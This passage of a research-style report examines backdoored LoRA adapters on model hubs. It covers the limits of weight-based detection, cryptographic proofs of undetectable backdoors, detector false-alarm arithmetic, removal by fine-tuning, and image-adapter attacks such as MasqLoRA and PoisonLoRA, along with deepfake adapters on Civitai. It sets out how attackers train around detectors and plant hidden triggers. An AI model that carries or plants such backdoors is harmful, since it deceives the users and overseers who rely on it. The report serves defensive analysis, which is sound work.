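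Khilar then attacked the method by adding its score to the training loss as a penalty, so the model learned the backdoor while keeping the trigger's score low. The method recovered none of these triggers. They still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy didn't change. The weights still contained traces of the trigger, but the rule for combining measurements from different layers missed them. A better rule might find them, but an attacker could then train against that rule too.

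These experiments used models with well under a billion parameters and changed the models' own weights instead of adding a LoRA. Khilar also cites TrojAI, a US government research program on backdoor detection, which concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Lelle's results at 7 billion parameters also suggest this. Whether any method of reading weights could rule out every backdoor is a separate, mathematical question.

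A defender can also monitor the model after deployment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites earlier research in which simple classifiers detected from a model's internal activity that a backdoor was about to act, with an AUC above 0.99. *Model-as-a-Trojan* notes that monitoring an agent's actions can catch the SilentCall backdoor, because stealing credentials requires an extra command. Monitoring doesn't require guessing the trigger in advance, but action monitoring has no commands to catch in the medical adapter, which only gives advice that looks sensible.

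### What a warning means when backdoors are rare

Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters, 100 of them poisoned. A detector catches 85% of the poisoned ones, close to Lelle's result without RFC phrases, and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,084 | 98,916 | 100,000 |

Only 85 of the 1,084 warnings, or 7.8%, are correct. A hub that removed every flagged adapter would delete about 12 clean ones for each poisoned one. Checking every flagged adapter by hand, at an hour each, would take one person about 27 working weeks. That person would also need some way to recognize a backdoor, because a warning is only a sign that there might be one.

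The detector would still be useful. It narrows the search from 100,000 adapters to about 1,000, and the risk in an adapter that passes drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,600. Running a second test with the same error rates on the flagged adapters would leave 72 poisoned and 10 clean ones, if the two tests' errors were independent. In practice the errors would probably be related, since the scores from Lelle's two detectors had a rank correlation of 0.74.

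The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.085% for half of the warnings to be correct. Showing that the rate is below even 0.1% would take tests on about 3,000 clean adapters without a single false alarm, and Lelle had only four clean adapters. The 85% detection rate is also optimistic if attackers train around the detector, as Khilar did. The detector might then flag 999 clean adapters and no poisoned ones.

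### Poisoned adapters outside the laboratory

Researchers have made thousands of poisoned adapters, and some of the material is public. Sun and colleagues released their benchmark, and two of the poisoned training sets they used are openly available on Hugging Face. *Model-as-a-Trojan* mentions a published LoRA adapter, built as a demonstration, that makes an agent leak data by email. Anyone counting backdoored adapters on a hub would have to separate such research files from attacks on real users.

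The attacks that security companies confirmed on Hugging Face in 2026 worked through code or chat templates. They included the imitation Privacy Filter, the fake Qwen2 models and Mir2k's GGUF files. The companies' scanners examine code and chat templates, so the cases they find can't show how common backdoored adapters are.

A lack of public reports would therefore be weak evidence that a hub has no poisoned adapters. Suppose someone eventually notices and reports one poisoned adapter in every 100. A hub with 100 poisoned adapters would then have a 37% chance of having no reports. A hub with 1,000 would likely have about ten, and almost certainly at least one. A lack of reports can therefore be evidence against a very large number of poisoned adapters, particularly crude ones that users would notice, but not against a few dozen carefully made ones. It is even weaker evidence if their triggers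 are secret phrases.

Attackers' incentives are a better reason to think that poisoned adapters are rare. A program that steals passwords can be profitable within hours. A hidden recommendation needs time, an audience and a customer willing to pay for it, and most adapters have few users. This applies less to an attacker with a particular target, such as a company known to use a certain prompt filter, because that attacker needs only one download.

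A behavioral survey would give a more direct answer. Someone would have to draw a random sample of adapters, load each on the right base model and try a wide range of phrases. If 1 in 1,000 adapters is poisoned and the test catches 85% of those, the sample would need about 3,500 adapters for a 95% chance of catching at least one. Each adapter would also need test questions suited to its task, and the survey would find only triggers similar to the phrases it tried.

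## Why inspecting weights cannot rule out a trigger

A larger survey with better detectors could find more poisoned adapters, but it couldn't certify that any particular adapter is free of backdoors. Although a single input that sets off a backdoor is enough to reveal it, certifying that an adapter has none requires showing that no input the model could receive would set one off. No current method seems able to show that for a large language model.

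### What a certificate would have to prove

Write X for the set of all possible inputs, f* for the base model with the adapter attached, and H(x) for the answers to input x that would be harmful. To show that the adapter is dangerous, a tester needs

f*(x) ∈ H(x) for at least one x in X.

A certificate of safety is the opposite claim:

f*(x) ∉ H(x) for every x in X.

If a certificate required that an adapter never give a harmful answer, even an adapter without a trigger would fail, because almost any language model gives a harmful answer to some prompt. A fairer certificate would require only that the adapter add no harmful answers that the base model wouldn't give by itself. Testers can compare the two one prompt at a time, because the base model is public. But a medical adapter without a trigger would probably still fail, since it makes some mistakes of its own.

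Someone also has to define H(x). As with behavioral tests, this is easier for a filter with two labels than for an adapter that gives medical advice.

*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* also defines the attacker's goal over all inputs. When the trigger is absent, the poisoned adapter's output may differ from the original's by at most ε. The closer an attacker gets to this goal, the fewer inputs could expose the backdoor.

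Ordinary testing gives a much weaker guarantee than a certificate. If an adapter answers 3,000 randomly chosen patient questions without harm, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such questions produce a harmful answer. This is useful evidence about a trigger that patients type by accident, but not about a secret phrase.

### How large the search is

A tester can't simply try every possible trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has

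150,000⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁵

sequences of five tokens. At a million prompts a second, trying them all would take about 2.4 trillion years, and each additional token multiplies the time by 150,000.

Real triggers are often easier to find than this suggests, because similar phrases may also work. In Lelle's prompt filter, RFC references in general worked 96% of the time on average. If the token "RFC" alone were enough, a tester could find it by trying every token in the vocabulary. Testing each token with ten hostile prompts, at 100 prompts a second, would take about four hours.

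This shortcut is unreliable, as Lelle's admin-token trigger showed. Even with the RFC trigger, citations of other standards with the same structure activated it only 17% of the time, so testing one kind of technical citation can't rule out a trigger that uses another. Attackers can also train an adapter to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) measured how the search for a trigger gets harder as the trigger gets more complicated. The planted behavior appeared only if a prompt contained all k chosen strings. Kaneko used the existing search method PICCOLO to propose likely triggers, then trained a second model to recognize the trigger from the backdoored model's responses. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correctly labeled examples. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many examples.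 With ten, most runs had not succeeded by the limit of 10,000 examples.

So a guided search can succeed where trying every sequence would be hopeless. But Kaneko's search relied on knowing the exact sentence that the backdoor produced, and someone testing the medical adapter wouldn't know which answer to search for.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to prove that finding the right trigger is infeasible for some models. A huge number of possible triggers would not prove this on its own.

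Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the bank's model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

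The definition depends on what the bank can examine. In the black-box case, the bank can only submit inputs and see outputs. In the white-box case, it also has every weight and the training data, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains. People who download adapters have the weights but usually not the training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box result uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The backdoored model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest, and behaves normally if it isn't. Anyone with the secret key can turn any input into a trigger. Without the key, finding a new trigger is as hard as forging a signature, even for someone who has already seen other triggers.

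This result holds for any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. Even someone with all the weights can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. They might still notice that the model contains a signature checker, because the design doesn't hide it.

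In the white-box result, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights, but the result covers only two simple kinds of network, both with one hidden layer of randomly chosen features. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. For networks with random Fourier features, which pass randomly weighted inputs through a cosine, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids, are hard. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption. For networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, the proof assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern that affects only a few of many noisy measurements, a problem called sparse PCA.

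The white-box backdoors have a weakness that the signatures avoid. The attacker activates one by adding the same secret change to any input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy it. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with a further finding about the random-Fourier version. People without the key can efficiently find even more effective changes to the input, so this backdoor, though undetectable, gives the attacker no real advantage.

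If backdoors are white-box undetectable, an efficient program can't distinguish backdoored models from honest ones, so it must certify both at nearly the same rate. An efficient program that never certifies a backdoored model must therefore reject almost every honest one.

### Extensions to deeper networks and language models

Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks. Their backdoor lets the attacker find pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoored and honest models then have nearly the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power makes an inspector only slightly better at telling them apart. Honest models also contain such pairs, although nobody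 can find them efficiently, so a certificate that none exist would be false even for an honest model.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) move closer to ordinary practice by altering image classifiers that are already trained. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time on average for each of three network designs. Three existing detectors flagged backdoored and clean models at rates that differed by only 12 percentage points on average. The formal proof compares the backdoored model with a clean copy that has random noise added to its weights, not with the original. The paper leaves open whether suitable triggers exist for language.

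*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but under much stronger assumptions. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs of the same size do the same thing, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. It also requires the honest developer to scramble the model as the last step of training. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, and publishers of ordinary adapters don't do it.

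In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues write cryptographic calculations directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, according to Kaneko. They claim that a defender who has all the weights still can't elicit the planted behavior without the secret. This differs from undetectability, because an inspector might notice something unusual in the network and still be unable to trigger it or learn what it does.

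| Work | Models it covers | What the defender can't do | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Distinguish it from the original by testing inputs | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Distinguish it from an honest model, even with the weights | Hard lattice problems or sparse PCA |
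| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Distinguish it from an honest model with more than a small advantage | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from using it |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Distinguish it from a clean model with added noise | Sparse PCA |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Obfuscated networks and language models | Distinguish it from an honest obfuscated model | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
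| Draguns and colleagues | Transformers with specially constructed weights | Find an input that activates the backdoor | Secure cryptographic functions |

### Whether these results apply to adapters

None of these results proves that a LoRA adapter for an ordinary trained language model can contain an undetectable backdoor.

The signature method adds a signature checker that runs alongside the original network. A LoRA file can only adjust matrices the base model already has, so the checker would have to fit into those adjustments. The results for random networks don't carry over either, because LoRA's A matrix starts out random but training normally changes it. Even if A stayed fixed, the layer would still compute Wx from the full input, so two inputs that A maps to the same output would usually produce different outputs from the layer. Choudhary and colleagues' proof requires comparison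 with a clean model that has random noise in its weights, but a clean adapter's changes come from training.

The work by Draguns and colleagues is probably the most relevant because it concerns transformers and an attacker who writes the weights directly. An adapter's publisher can also do this, since they can put any numbers in the matrices A and B. But it is unclear whether low-rank changes to an already trained model have enough capacity for the cryptographic calculations.

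Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. This is sensible advice for adapters, although the theorems don't establish it for them. If their assumptions hold, the theorems rule out an efficient detector that works on every kind of model. A detector that works on every ordinary LoRA adapter may still be possible, but nobody appears to have built one or proved that it can't exist.

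### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

Most attacks on adapters that researchers have tested plant the backdoor by training on poisoned examples. Kaneko proves that this method can't produce the one-sided secrecy of a digital signature.

The attacker trains a model on examples labeled according to P, the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger. If the finished model activates on the right inputs, including new ones, then the training procedure has learned P from those examples. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn P too. If P is too hard to learn efficiently, the attacker can't plant the trigger this way.

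Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, changing all their weights instead of using LoRA. In one test, each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the trigger depended on whether the number at one secret position was large. In another, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16. Kaneko also tested three earlier attacks on text. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and a separately trained defender's model distinguished triggers from other inputs, compared with 50% for guessing.

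| Trigger | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

The attacker's models did memorize most of the training examples for the weighted sum, but they couldn't apply the rule to new inputs.

This result helps defenders who have already discovered a backdoor and collected many examples of its trigger, because they can train a filter to recognize new versions. It doesn't help someone certify an unknown adapter, because Kaneko assumes that the defender already has labeled examples, and getting those is the hard part. The proof also covers only information that enters through the labels, so it doesn't limit a publisher who writes the weights directly.

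A defender may not need to reconstruct the trigger if a monitor can detect it when it arrives. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem. According to Kaneko's summary of the results, an efficient monitor exists whenever the attacker must choose from an efficiently learnable class of functions. If the attacker can choose any reasonably sized circuit, no efficient monitor works in every case, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible.

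### A safe file can be unsafe in combination

Even a perfect certificate for one adapter would apply only to the exact setup examined. A user may load the adapter on another version of the base model, combine it with other adapters, or change its strength.

In the earlier scoring example, only the medical adapter favored the supplement brand. Suppose instead that the medical and style adapters each add 2 points to the brand's score, while the base model still scores general advice 3 points higher than the brand.

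| What the user loads | Points added to the brand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medical adapter only | 2 | General advice leads by 1 |
| Style adapter only | 2 | General advice leads by 1 |
| Both at full strength | 4 | The brand leads by 1 |
| Both at half strength | 2 | General advice leads by 1 |

Two testers could each examine one of these adapters and correctly report that it never recommends the brand, while a user who loads both together gets the recommendation. One attacker could publish both adapters under different accounts, or two honest publishers could create such a pair by accident.

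A hub can't test every combination of adapters. The 796 LoRAs shared for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in May 2025 form 316,410 possible pairs and about 84 million groups of three, without counting different merging weights. Changing the merging weights can make a large difference. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, the attacker adjusts the balance between clean and poisoned parts after training to choose between a more reliable backdoor and fewer accidental activations.

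Numerical precision could matter too, because rounding the weights (quantization) can change which of two answers scores higher when their scores are nearly equal. But rounding is unlikely to disable a strong backdoor. *LoRAScan* (2026) reports that in tests on a DeepSeek model, quantization reduced the success rate of a backdoor for harmful requests only from 85.9% to 85.1%. Two other backdoors, for negative answers and refusals, still worked every time.

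A useful certificate would therefore have to specify the base model's version, every adapter and its weight, the merging method, the chat template and the precision. Changing any of these would require a new check. A positive finding would need the same details, because a backdoor that works in one setup may fail in another.

### Proving properties mathematically

Formal verification avoids trying inputs one at a time by calculating what a network could do over a whole range of inputs. For a single small layer, this is easy. Take a rank-1 adapter whose correction is α(a·x)b, and suppose that every number in x lies between −1 and 1. Then

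|a·x| ≤ |a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_k|.

If a is (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), the product a·x is at most 0.4 in size for every allowed input. With α = 1, the adapter is therefore guaranteed to add no more than 0.4 times b to the layer's output, whatever the trigger is.

The difficulty comes from combining many layers. If each of 32 layers could double a change from the layer before, the guaranteed limit would grow by a factor of 2³², or about 4.3 billion. A limit that large would prove nothing useful, even if the actual change were tiny. More careful methods give tighter limits but require much more computation.

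Researchers have verified properties of relatively small networks, often only for inputs close to a given example. Nobody appears to have verified a multi-billion-parameter language model's answers for all prompts. Bogdanov and colleagues note that some developers train networks with limits on how much a change can grow, which makes guarantees easier to obtain. Someone who downloads an adapter for an existing model can't add such limits without retraining the model.

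### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user could also try to disable any backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the model's outputs. This provably neutralizes backdoors that rely on changes to the input smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows how much noise the defender will use can choose a larger change. The method is also harder to apply to text, because replacing a word with a random one can change the meaning of a question.

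Further training on clean examples is more practical for adapters. In the DeepSeek tests, this fine-tuning greatly weakened all three backdoors, while pruning, which removes some of the weights, weakened them much less.

| Planted behavior | No treatment: with trigger / without | Fine-tuning: with trigger / without | Pruning: with trigger / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 85.9% / 24.6% | 10.1% / 8.5% | 86.7% / 48.3% |
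| Negative answers | 100% / 1.3% | 1.6% / 0.2% | 86.3% / 11.3% |
| Refusals | 100% / 2.1% | 9.4% / 9.5% | 69.8% / 5.6% |

After fine-tuning, the trigger made almost no difference, so the backdoors had nearly disappeared. But the model also refused ordinary requests more often than before.

Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored image classifiers on a small amount of clean data. The attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for one type of network on pictures of house numbers, but stayed above 99% for two others on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images usually recovered quickly, which could mislead a user into thinking the backdoor was gone.

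Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into a somewhat larger one that behaves identically but doesn't change under ordinary gradient-based fine-tuning. The conversion adds a layer, so it doesn't directly apply to a LoRA file. But a user who fine-tunes to remove a backdoor still can't confirm that it worked, because nobody can measure how well an unknown trigger works afterward.

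Theoretical work on "oblivious defense" (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) aims to guarantee that a backdoor is removed without having to detect it. Kaneko calls this the natural response when a defender can't obtain examples of the trigger. It is promising because it avoids the search for a trigger, but adapter users can't rely on the guarantees until they extend to large language models.

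### Proving how someone trained an adapter

A user who could confirm that the publisher had trained the adapter honestly would have less need to search its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a particular algorithm ran correctly on particular data. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because the white-box attack in their paper changes only those numbers. The user could supply those numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together.

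A proof of correct training works best when the user chooses the data and pays someone else only for computing time. An adapter's publisher normally chooses the data too. A proof that the publisher trained a medical adapter correctly on a certain file would be valid even if the file contained poisoned examples.

Training data is much easier to inspect than weights. A person could read all 571 examples used to train one of Lelle's poisoned adapters in an afternoon. Twenty-five hostile prompts that all begin with the same obscure citation and are labeled "harmless" would be hard to miss. A disguised trigger in a set of 100,000 examples would be much harder to notice.

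If the publisher releases the data and settings, the user may not need a cryptographic proof. LoRA training takes little enough compute that the user can inspect the data and train a new adapter. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* reports that about 89% of the adapters it surveyed either had no released training data or were trained directly on public datasets. The figure combines these two groups, so readers can't tell from it how many adapters a user could reproduce.

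## How image-model adapter sites compare

Few people who download an adapter will inspect its weights or retrain it from published data. Adapters for image models are easier to check, because people can look at the pictures made with them. Civitai, one of the largest sites for sharing these adapters, shows sample pictures on the adapters' pages. Visitors can see the advertised effect at once, which a language adapter's model card can't show, but the pictures don't expose a trigger that the publisher keeps secret.

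### What a Civitai page shows

An image model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. An adapter might teach the model an oil-painting style, a cartoon character or a type of clothing. According to *Customization under Fire* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), adapter files are often between 2 and 200 megabytes, and their pages list a recommended strength and one or more "trigger words".

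On these sites, a trigger word, such as "bichu" for one oil-painting adapter, is a harmless word that the author tells users to type to get the advertised effect. A backdoor's trigger works similarly, but the attacker doesn't tell users about it.

| What a user wants to know | Image adapter on Civitai | Language adapter on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| What the adapter is for | Sample pictures show it | The card describes it in words |
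| How to get the advertised effect | The page lists trigger words and a strength | The card may give sample code or a prompt format |
| Whether it works | The user can generate pictures on the site | The user normally has to load it on the base model |
| Whether it has an undisclosed trigger | No information | No information |

Civitai also has its own currency, Buzz, which users spend to generate pictures, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Users can tip authors in Buzz or offer a bounty for the best model of a requested style or person. 404 Media reported the launch of bounties in *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*. Authors in Civitai's creator program can cash out what they earn.

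Civitai trained 868,069 LoRAs a month, according to a case study by the computing company Runpod that Chen and colleagues cite. That is 24 times the number of results that a search for "LoRA" returned on Hugging Face in 2025. But users may never publish many of the adapters trained on Civitai.

Laufer and colleagues' family trees showed that adapters became more common when users moved from Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, to Flux, released in August 2024. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 7,119 Stable Diffusion LoRAs and 3,072 Flux LoRAs on Civitai, including only those that had at least 250 downloads and named their base model in the title. Flux had therefore reached 43% of Stable Diffusion's total within about five months of its release.

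### MasqLoRA: a "cool car" that becomes a cat

*Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) pointed out that the methods for teaching an image model a new subject from a few pictures also work when the pictures don't match the words paired with them. In the CVPR paper *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), Lyu, Xu and colleagues applied this idea to shared adapters. With their adapter, MasqLoRA, an image model draws a car when prompted for "a car" but a cat when prompted for "a cool car".

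Simply mixing mismatched examples into the training data worked only 5.4% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The two phrases are so similar in meaning that training for one interferes with training for the other, and a LoRA has few weights for separating them.

MasqLoRA therefore also changes the text encoder, the part of the model that turns a prompt into lists of numbers. During training, s₁ measures how similar the trigger's numbers are to those for "cat", and s₂ how similar they are to those for "car", both on a scale from −1 to 1. Training tries to reduce

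(1 − s₁)² + (1 + s₂)²,

which becomes smaller as the trigger moves toward "cat" and away from "car". If s₁ rises from 0.5 to 1 and s₂ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, for example, the total falls from 3.86 to 2.25. The rest of the model then receives something close to a request for a cat, which it already knows how to draw. The method also gives poisoned examples up to six times the normal weight in the noisiest steps, where the model settles the overall shape of the picture.

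Lyu and colleagues report 99.8% attack success on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on the larger SDXL. Each figure is an average over three targets (a cat, a dog and a plane), with 5,000 triggered pictures per target. A language model judged whether each picture showed the target. The compromised adapter's pictures of ordinary cars matched their prompts almost as well as a clean adapter's.

In a harder version, adapters for artistic styles contained hidden violent or sexual content, with "high-quality" as the trigger. Success rates ranged from 75% to 88%. People often type "high-quality" in image prompts, so an attacker who used this trigger would reach many users but would probably get caught quickly.

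Users often load several adapters together, so the researchers stacked up to four MasqLoRA adapters. With four, the attack's success rate fell to 91.6% for objects and 65.5% for styles, and ordinary pictures matched their prompts less well. All the stacked adapters were poisoned, so the test doesn't show what happens when a user adds clean ones. The paper doesn't report uploading any adapters to a real sharing site.

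### Poisoned adapters on live sites

Chen and colleagues did test their attack, PoisonLoRA, on Civitai and the Chinese site Liblib. It has two forms:

- In concept hijacking, an ordinary word such as "sportswear" adds a brand's logo to the picture, or another common word adds a link to a phishing site. The attacker uses a popular adapter to generate fewer than 20 training pictures, adds the logo or link to copies of them, and trains a lookalike adapter on both sets.
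- In task injection, a secret phrase makes the adapter produce sexual or bloody pictures. The attacker needs no pictures and edits some of the adapter's attention weights directly, so that the model treats the phrase like a banned word. This took 17 seconds, compared with almost five minutes to train an ordinary adapter.

Users change an adapter's strength, load it on other base models and merge it, and any of these could break a backdoor. To prepare for this, each training step first shifts the adapter's weights by

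δ = ρ∇L / ‖∇L‖,

where L is the training loss, ∇L points in the direction in which L rises fastest, and ρ sets the size of the shift. Training then corrects the adapter as if it had been damaged in this way, which favors backdoors that survive small changes.

The researchers uploaded the hijacking adapters privately and used the sites' own generators to make 100 pictures for each setting. They didn't upload the task-injection adapters because sexual or bloody pictures would have broken the sites' rules. The table gives their results on Civitai.

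| Test on Civitai | Brand logo | Phishing link |
|---|---|---|
| Success with copies of five popular adapters | 96–100% | 85–100% |
| Success on four base models | 94–100% | 94–100% |
| Success after two to five merges | 100% | 100% |
| Highest rate of accidental activation | 24% | 0% |

Both sites accepted the adapters. According to Chen and colleagues, the sites moderate pictures and compare file hashes to catch reposts, but they don't inspect weights for hidden behavior. Nobody else could see or use the adapters, and the researchers deleted them after the experiments, so the test doesn't show how long they would have stayed up once users could report them.

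Accidental activation is a bigger weakness than the paper's summary suggests. With two of the five samplers (noise-removal procedures) tested, the logo appeared in about a quarter of pictures whose prompts didn't contain the trigger, often enough that someone would probably complain.

The perfect score after five merges probably depended on the merges keeping the poisoned adapter close to full strength. In a separate test with one adapter, three of the four attacks almost never worked at half strength but worked more than 90% of the time at full strength, so the backdoor would probably have disappeared early on if each merge had halved the poisoned adapter's share. When the researchers gave a clean adapter 1.5 times the poisoned one's weight, the phishing attack's success fell to between 22% and 75%, depending on which style words were in the prompt.

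Chen and colleagues expect attackers to offer free imitations of popular paid adapters. In a pilot, lookalike versions gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. The lookalikes were presumably harmless, since Chen and colleagues report that the poisoned uploads were private. People who compared pictures from poisoned and original adapters preferred the poisoned ones 40–60% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

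The researchers also tried PEFTGuard, the weight classifier by Sun and colleagues, after training it on 200 clean and 200 poisoned image adapters. In its best configuration, it detected all 50 poisoned adapters in the test but also flagged 16 of the 50 clean ones. When the type of planted content was absent from the training data, it still detected all 50 but flagged 22 clean ones. On a site that receives thousands of adapters a day, false alarms at these rates would make it useless on its own.

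Lyu and colleagues suggest checking an image adapter by comparing how similar "car" and "cool car" are before and after loading it, then repeating this with other common adjectives. A clean adapter changes the similarity slightly, while MasqLoRA made it drop sharply. The test is sensible and easy to run, but they report no false-alarm rate, and a list of common adjectives wouldn't include a secret phrase such as a password.

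### Adapters that imitate real people

The largest documented harm from image adapters comes from models that make realistic pictures of particular people, and it involves no hidden trigger. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", almost all of them made for this purpose. Four-fifths had a LoRA tag. Together they were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

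Some of the people depicted were not well known. More than 1,000 models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Model authors' descriptions and online tutorials suggest that 20 pictures of someone, 15 minutes and a good consumer graphics card are enough to make such an adapter.

Hawkins and colleagues also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai and Hugging Face and labeled about 2,080 as deepfake models. Of these, 96% depicted women.

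| Base model family | Deepfake models on Civitai | Share of that family's models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 799 | 11% |
| Flux | 1,085 | 35% |

In December 2024, 44.3% of new Flux LoRAs on Civitai were deepfake models. The researchers couldn't count the sexual pictures people made with them, because people make most of these pictures on private computers and the researchers generated no pictures themselves. But 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and some descriptions mentioned nudity.

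A small group did much of the uploading. One account published 975 of the "Celebrity" models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders published only one. Tips can't have been much of a motive, because the models received about $1,500 worth of Buzz in total, or roughly four cents each. Bounties may have mattered more. A study by Stanford and Indiana University researchers, not yet peer reviewed, found that 86% of the deepfake requests on Civitai involved LoRAs, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*.

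Civitai's rules at the time prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on the site, but didn't clearly prohibit a model that could make them, as long as its sample pictures weren't suggestive.

### The ban and the payment dispute

Card processors did more to change these rules than the study did. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that earlier in 2025, Civitai had stopped authors from earning money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find. Civitai still lost its card processor and paused card payments from May 23.

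On May 22 Civitai announced in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove all models and pictures based on real people, including content suitable for children. It said it had to make the change to continue talks with specialist payment companies. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. A similar site, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted celebrity and pornographic models, also under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

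The ban was not fully effective. Users had copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, and in early 2026 Biometric Update, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that deepfake requests and responses were still available on Civitai.

Civitai has since turned Civitai Green, a safe-for-work view of the site, into a separate service that takes cards. In April 2026 it made civitai.com the safe-for-work site and moved mature content to civitai.red, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, which attributes the split largely to payment processors. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* adds that civitai.red accepts only cryptocurrency, but Sogni is a competitor and has a reason to stress this. The split seems to have lasted into late 2026, and there is no sign that Civitai has lifted the ban on real people on either site.

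### What carries over to language adapters

Moderators can find most deepfake adapters by reading titles, tags and descriptions and looking at sample pictures, because authors have to tell users whom an adapter depicts. This works less well when the adapter depicts a private person whom no moderator recognizes, or when its author uses a code name. The same approach works for a language adapter whose card openly describes harmful behavior. It fails for the medical adapter with the hidden supplement recommendation, because its card, like PoisonLoRA's sample pictures, shows only the useful part. Payment companies also can't pressure a site over behavior that nobody has noticed.

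An unwanted logo in an image is easier to notice than unwanted advice in text. A user can see that a logo doesn't belong in an oil painting, but a recommended supplement looks like part of a normal answer. When the trigger is a secret phrase that ordinary users never type, they see neither the logo nor the advice.

An attack's high success rate on one kind of model doesn't guarantee a high rate on the other. The merging attack LoRATK worked more than 95% of the time on Llama. When Chen and colleagues adapted it to image models, it added the logo to 4.27% of pictures, compared with 4% for clean adapters. However, they were comparing it with their own method and may not have tuned it well.

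On-site generation is probably the most useful idea for language-model hubs to borrow. Civitai runs adapters on its own servers, so it can intervene while they are in use. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes a measure that automatically steers the model away from drawing children when a prompt has a mature theme. A site could also check whether a logo or web address keeps appearing in one adapter's pictures, or a brand name in a language adapter's answers. These checks would not cover people who download an adapter and run it at home, which is how most language adapters reach their users.

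## Content rules and takedowns on Hugging Face

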